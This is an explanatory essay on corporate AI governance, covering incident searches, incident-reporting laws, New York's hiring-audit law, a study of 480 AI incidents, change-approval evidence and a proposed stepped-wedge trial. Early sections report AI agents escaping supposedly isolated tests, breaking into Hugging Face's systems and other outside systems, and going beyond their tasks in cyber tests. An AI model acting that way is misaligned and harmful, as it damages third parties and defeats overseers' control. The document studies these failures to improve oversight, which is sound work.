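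A company's own search for incidents can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had left out some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. They also discovered a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

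### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

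Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems first and stopped it by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, the Californian broadcaster KQED reports. Hugging Face routinely watches for intruders. OpenAI apparently wasn't monitoring its test closely enough to see that the agents had left, and a company that learns of an incident from its victim can no longer contain it early.

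OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets. OpenAI may have meant only its own customers' data, but a company should state whose data its notice covers. OpenAI promised stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

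California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports.

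No court has ruled on these claims. The gap between 80 and 27 may depend partly on what counts as an incident. If the larger figure is right, though, the public could not have judged OpenAI's safety record from what the company published. The court should also be careful to penalise concealment rather than the number of incidents found. Companies that search their logs thoroughly will find more incidents, so penalising the number would discourage searching.

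California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted only the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the penalty would be about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The penalty would be far larger if the court counted every user the company allegedly misled, but the order to change its practices could still matter more.

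Neither company could plausibly blame a customer, since each had built the agents and was running them itself. In Anthropic's four earlier cases, one outside partner had built all the evaluations, and a faulty configuration connected them to the open internet although the model had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic still had to find and notify the victims, much as the shop would have to answer for an error in a vendor's model.

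### Governance has to start before the first test

The police tip and the Hugging Face attack both came from tests, and some of Anthropic's other cases came from ordinary internal work, such as a researcher's statistics project. None of the incidents began with a product launch, so a company that waits until launch day to open a register entry would have had no owner, limits or stop procedure for any of them.

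Outside testers face the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

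A sensible rule is to treat a system as deployed as soon as it can affect anything outside its test environment, even if only engineers use it. The refund agent would then need an owner, a payment limit and a log before its first test with the live payment service. Applying these requirements to every experiment would slow research, so a company could exempt tests in a sealed environment. But somebody should check that the environment is sealed before each run, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had wrongly believed that theirs were isolated.

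### Who must report an incident

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but each covers only some companies and some kinds of harm.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
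| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
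| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Any organisation that controls the personal data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Since 25 May 2018 |

Under Article 73, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. Providers may send an incomplete report first. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation, so preserving the records becomes a legal duty. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. But like the duty to monitor, Article 73 may have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

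California's definition is narrow because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, and California sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, and the shop doesn't develop frontier models. If the agent disclosed a European customer's address, the data protection law would apply. The shop would also have to tell the customer without undue delay if the risk to them was high. US states have their own breach laws, but many cover data such as social security and card numbers, so disclosing an address and an order history may not trigger them.

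These deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, not when it happens. Anthropic told the police within nine days of finding the false tip, which would have met a 15-day limit, but the tip was 81 days old by then. The shop should therefore record when each incident began, when somebody noticed it and when those affected heard about it, and set its own targets for both delays.

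## Do these principles reduce harm?

No strong evidence yet shows that corporate AI governance as a whole reduces harm, although some of its parts have better support. A company can adopt a principle without following it, or follow it without preventing harm, so researchers need separate evidence on adoption, compliance and harm prevention. For example, the refund shop could name an owner for every system and still lose money because the owners never look at the logs.

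### What executives report

The best recent figures on adoption come from IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East. Nearly all said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But Gibson reports that only 37% said their governance system could scale with their use of agents, and that the same share had a board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in governance.

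IBM has a commercial interest in finding gaps, while the executives have a reason to make their companies look responsible. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The wording is also loose enough that a company can "formally assign" responsibility with one line in board minutes. Eight in ten executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but "incident" could mean anything from a security breach to a wrong decision by an AI system.

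Comparing answers within the survey is safer than relying on any single percentage. Companies seem to take the easier steps first, since far more have assigned responsibility than have measured their exposure. Of the organisations where an incident reached top leadership, only 40% cited a change to their AI governance in response. When deployment gets ahead of governance, 56% of executives continue within agreed risk limits, and about a third wait until governance is ready.

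Companies can also misjudge themselves when the organization asking has nothing to sell. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, asked financial firms in 2018 and 2019 how well they managed changes to their technology, and most reported mature capabilities. But according to the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), failed changes were consistently among the top causes of the incidents that firms reported, and accounted for 17% of nearly 1,000 material incidents in 2019.

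### What happened to New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a rare test of compliance because outsiders can check whether employers have published what it requires. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent auditor to check the tools for race and gender bias every year, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tools.

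The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

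The 95% of employers with missing reports didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law, or has hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which ones don't.

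Some employers had a reason not to publish their audit results. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published report of bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

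A duty is much easier to check when its scope is visible. Several US states and cities require employers to put a salary range in job adverts, and anyone can see whether an advert includes one. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025) found that about a quarter of the adverts covered by early laws left the range out. Employers clearly ignore some visible rules too, but regulators can identify which employers to contact.

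Official enforcement in New York did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city officials clearly missed a lot, although these were only possible violations and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city.

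New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the city handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations on its own. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. It also depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

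A company can make the same mistake internally. If each team at the shop decides whether its tool counts as AI, an empty row in the register doesn't show whether the team has no AI or just didn't report it. The shop can fix this by making every team file an entry, even if the entry is only "no AI, because this tool follows fixed rules", and having someone outside the team check a sample.

Even perfect compliance with Local Law 144 might not have made hiring fairer. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer could publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Federal discrimination law would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case.

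### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to connect governance with what happens when AI systems fail. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring a deployed system, which left 480 incidents.

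Software then searched the reports for evidence that somebody had met each of nine duties from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data protection law. One was the EU requirement that providers monitor high-risk systems after deployment. The results depended heavily on who had discovered the incident.

| Who discovered the incident | Incidents | Rated compliant or partly compliant with the monitoring duty | Share |
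|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawyers | 456 | 24 | 5.3% |

The software judged whether an organisation had complied partly by how the incident came to light, so the two columns measure almost the same thing. A large difference between the rows was therefore close to inevitable, and it doesn't show that monitoring makes companies behave better. Mumtaz and colleagues report p < 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't fix this problem.

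The comparison also measures compliance instead of harm, so it doesn't show that the 24 incidents hurt fewer people or ended sooner. To find out whether monitoring prevents harm, researchers would also need data on systems that never had an incident, which the database doesn't cover.

The sample is also small and unusual. If a company finds and fixes a fault before anyone outside notices, the incident will probably never reach a public database. The 24 incidents that did may come mostly from companies that are unusually open about their failures, and such companies may be more careful in other ways. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

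All 480 incidents happened before the monitoring duty applied to anyone, since the study appeared in May 2026 and the duty could not have taken effect before that August. A rating of "non-compliant" therefore means only that the public reports contained no sign of the kind of monitoring the law would later require. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest may not mention the software company's monitoring even if it exists. Nobody has yet compared the automated ratings with experts' judgements; Mumtaz and colleagues list this as future work.

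Despite these limits, Mumtaz and colleagues estimate that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations monitored their systems, and they recommend introducing monitoring first. They warn against reading the projection as a causal effect. Monitoring may well be the right place to start, but a better reason than the projection is that a company can't fix faults it doesn't know about.

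Outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents in the study. In 57.5% of all incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred. The true share discovered by outsiders is surely lower because companies keep many incidents private. But a company that relies only on its own monitors will miss problems that its customers can see, so it should give customers an easy way to report them.

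### Evidence from ordinary software

Software companies have argued for decades about how to approve changes, and there is much more data on that question than on AI governance. DORA, a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018, surveys technology workers about their practices and results. One of its main measures is the *change fail rate*, the share of releases that need immediate repair or rollback.

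Many companies send important changes for approval to a board outside the team that wrote them. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that in its 2019 research, more formal outside review was associated with slower delivery, and there was no evidence that it was associated with a lower change fail rate. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow board save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

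Small releases make faults easier to find and undo, even if they don't make them rarer. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. A release with one change has a 1% chance of failing, while a release with 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The expected number of faults per change is the same in both cases, but when the large release fails, engineers have to search 50 changes for the cause, and a rollback also removes the 49 or so that were fine.

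DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as the team writes it, with automated tests to catch errors early. People still can't approve their own work. DORA keeps a role for boards in coordinating teams and deciding trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

This survey research relies on respondents to report their own practices and results accurately. Companies may also create boards in response to serious failures, in which case boards and failures would appear together even if the boards helped. DORA warns that companies often respond to instability by adding approvals.

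The FCA's review relies less on opinion, as it analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of changes that firms classed as major. Approval boards accepted more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

The boards may still have helped, despite those figures. Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board, and teams may prepare better when they know a board will question them. But a board that never rejects anything resembles the tired reviewers who approve nearly every action an agent proposes. The FCA suggests that many boards do more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to check their quality.

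The FCA also found, as DORA did, that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old did better than those with newer ones. This supports having governance, though not necessarily an approval board. However, it is only a correlation, and the review's averages imply a sample of roughly 25 to 30 firms. Firms with stable, well-run technology may have less reason to reorganise their governance.

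For the refund agent, this evidence favours frequent small updates, automated tests and a working rollback. It gives weaker support to making the agent's engineers wait a month for a committee. It also has little bearing on the independent validator who repeats the tests on new cases, because the boards in these studies mostly reviewed evidence that other people had produced.

### AI-written code and the number of changes

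AI coding tools make these questions more urgent, because they let teams change software faster than anyone can review it. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Those who relied more on AI reported that their teams delivered more changes, but that the changes were less stable. In the 2024 survey, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery and more instability.

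Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster. That is plausible, but two surveys can't show whether stability will catch up. The finding is somewhat more credible because it comes from Google, which sells AI coding tools and has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a METR experiment cited in the survey report, AI tools slowed developers by 19%, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The 2025 survey is also becoming dated, because 61% of its respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works largely on its own. Today's coding agents could increase instability by producing more code, or reduce it by testing code more thoroughly.

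DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts an early dip in productivity when companies adopt AI. Part of the dip comes from what DORA calls a *verification tax*, the time developers spend checking generated code. Testing and change approval then have to expand to handle the greater volume of code. The report is a guide to estimating returns, based largely on earlier research, and DORA describes its calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate", according to InfoQ (2026).

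InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's engineers, with the help of AI, more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month. The company reviewed its quality controls as a result and changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back code, among other things.

The average firm in the FCA's review made 35,000 changes a year, which at a failure rate of 1.6% means 560 incidents. If AI doubled the number of changes and the rate stayed the same, the firm would have 1,120 incidents. To stay at 560, it would have to halve the failure rate, which it couldn't do by asking the same few people to approve twice as many changes.

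### Criticisms of corporate AI governance

Critics often call governance a substitute for safety. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies, uses the term *performative governance* for checklists that look thorough but don't test whether a system is safe. It proposes its own framework to fix this, with an index and an audit card, but others could easily turn that framework into the same kind of checklist.

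The criticism is fair for documents that never affect a decision, but some paperwork makes other checks possible. Without a log, nobody can recheck the refund agent's decisions, and without a written limit on errors, the owner can always decide that the latest figure is good enough. The shop can test its own paperwork by counting how many systems it delayed, restricted or rejected last year because of a review. If it finds none out of 40, either the teams built every system well or the reviews are a formality. The shop could plant a known fault in the next submission to help find out which.

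A related criticism is that companies assess themselves. The employers in New York chose whether to be audited, and the guidance for US banks, SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standard. Companies reply that outsiders don't know enough about their systems to judge them, and New York's officials did miss most of what the state's auditors found.

Both sides are partly right, and the remedy is to let outsiders check the evidence a company collects. An auditor could draw 200 refund decisions at random from the log and recheck them without knowing how the model works. The auditor must choose the sample, and the company must publish the result even if it is bad. New York's law required independent auditors, but this helped little when employers could decide whether to hire one.

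The third complaint, from people who want companies to deploy AI faster, is that delay also harms people. Customers wait longer for refunds, and patients go without tools that might help them. These losses are easy to overlook because incident reports don't cover systems that a company hasn't launched.

A company can at least compare the two costs. Suppose the refund agent would save the shop $50,000 a month and validation takes one month. If the agent had a fault that would cost $1 million, and only validation would catch it in time, the delay would pay for itself when:

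probability of such a fault > $50,000 / $1,000,000 = 5%

For a tool that suggests meeting titles, no plausible fault would do enough harm to justify delaying the launch by a month. This is the main argument for risk tiers. The decision is harder when delay and faults would harm different people. For example, a shop may save on wages by launching a system early, while a customer has their address leaked. A launch may also bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect. Hospitals that adopted the first sepsis model early would have lost little by waiting for an independent test.

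### An experiment that could settle the matter

A company could test whether a control works by introducing it in different business units in random order. This design, which medical researchers call a *stepped-wedge trial*, suits a control that the company already plans to introduce everywhere, because every unit eventually gets it.

Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 20 similar shops, each with its own refund agent. Engineers now test their own changes, and the chain wants to know whether independent validation of every change would reduce wrong decisions. It draws lots to divide the shops into four groups of five. Every three months, another group starts validation.

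| Independent validation? | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group C | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group D | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Without a random order, the best-run shops would volunteer to go first and make validation look effective. Comparing shops in the same months avoids counting improvements in the models as an effect of validation, as a simple before-and-after comparison would.

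The group also has to measure harm the same way in every shop. Every month, clerks who don't know which shops have started would recheck 200 random decisions from each one. The group shouldn't count the incidents that shops report, because a control that helps people notice failures would raise the count even while it reduced harm. The rechecks would also avoid the flaw in the study of 480 incidents, since the clerks would measure errors regardless of how anyone discovered them.

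Over 15 months, the clerks would recheck 60,000 decisions, half of them from shops with validation. If validation cut the error rate from 4% to 3%, a simple comparison would need about 5,300 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The planned sample is larger because decisions within one shop tend to resemble each other. The checks would take 3,000 hours at three minutes each and cost about $90,000 at $30 an hour, or $4,500 per shop.

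The group should also record how long changes wait for approval, since validation that reduces errors but delays urgent repairs might do more harm than good. It should publish what it will measure before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick whichever figure improved.

Withholding a protection that people already have good reason to trust would be wrong. Every shop should keep its payment limit and its restrictions on customer data throughout, and the group should randomise only controls whose value is in doubt. Staff may also talk to each other, so shops still waiting for validation might start copying it early, which would make validation look less effective than it is.

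The trial would not show how validation affects rare disasters. If each shop had one serious data leak every five years, the 20 shops together would have only about five during the trial, too few to show whether validation had halved the rate. To measure that, many companies would have to pool their records, perhaps through a regulator or an insurer, and use the same definition of an incident. For now, tests with planted faults are a better way to study controls against such events.

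Europe's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, and researchers could also compare hiring tools launched shortly before that date, which are largely exempt, with those launched shortly after. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised trial because companies choose when to launch, and a company with a doubtful tool has a reason to launch it before the rules start. Researchers couldn't rely on reported incidents, because the rules will require more companies to report them. They would need access to a random sample of decisions from both groups, which companies are unlikely to grant unless a regulator asks.
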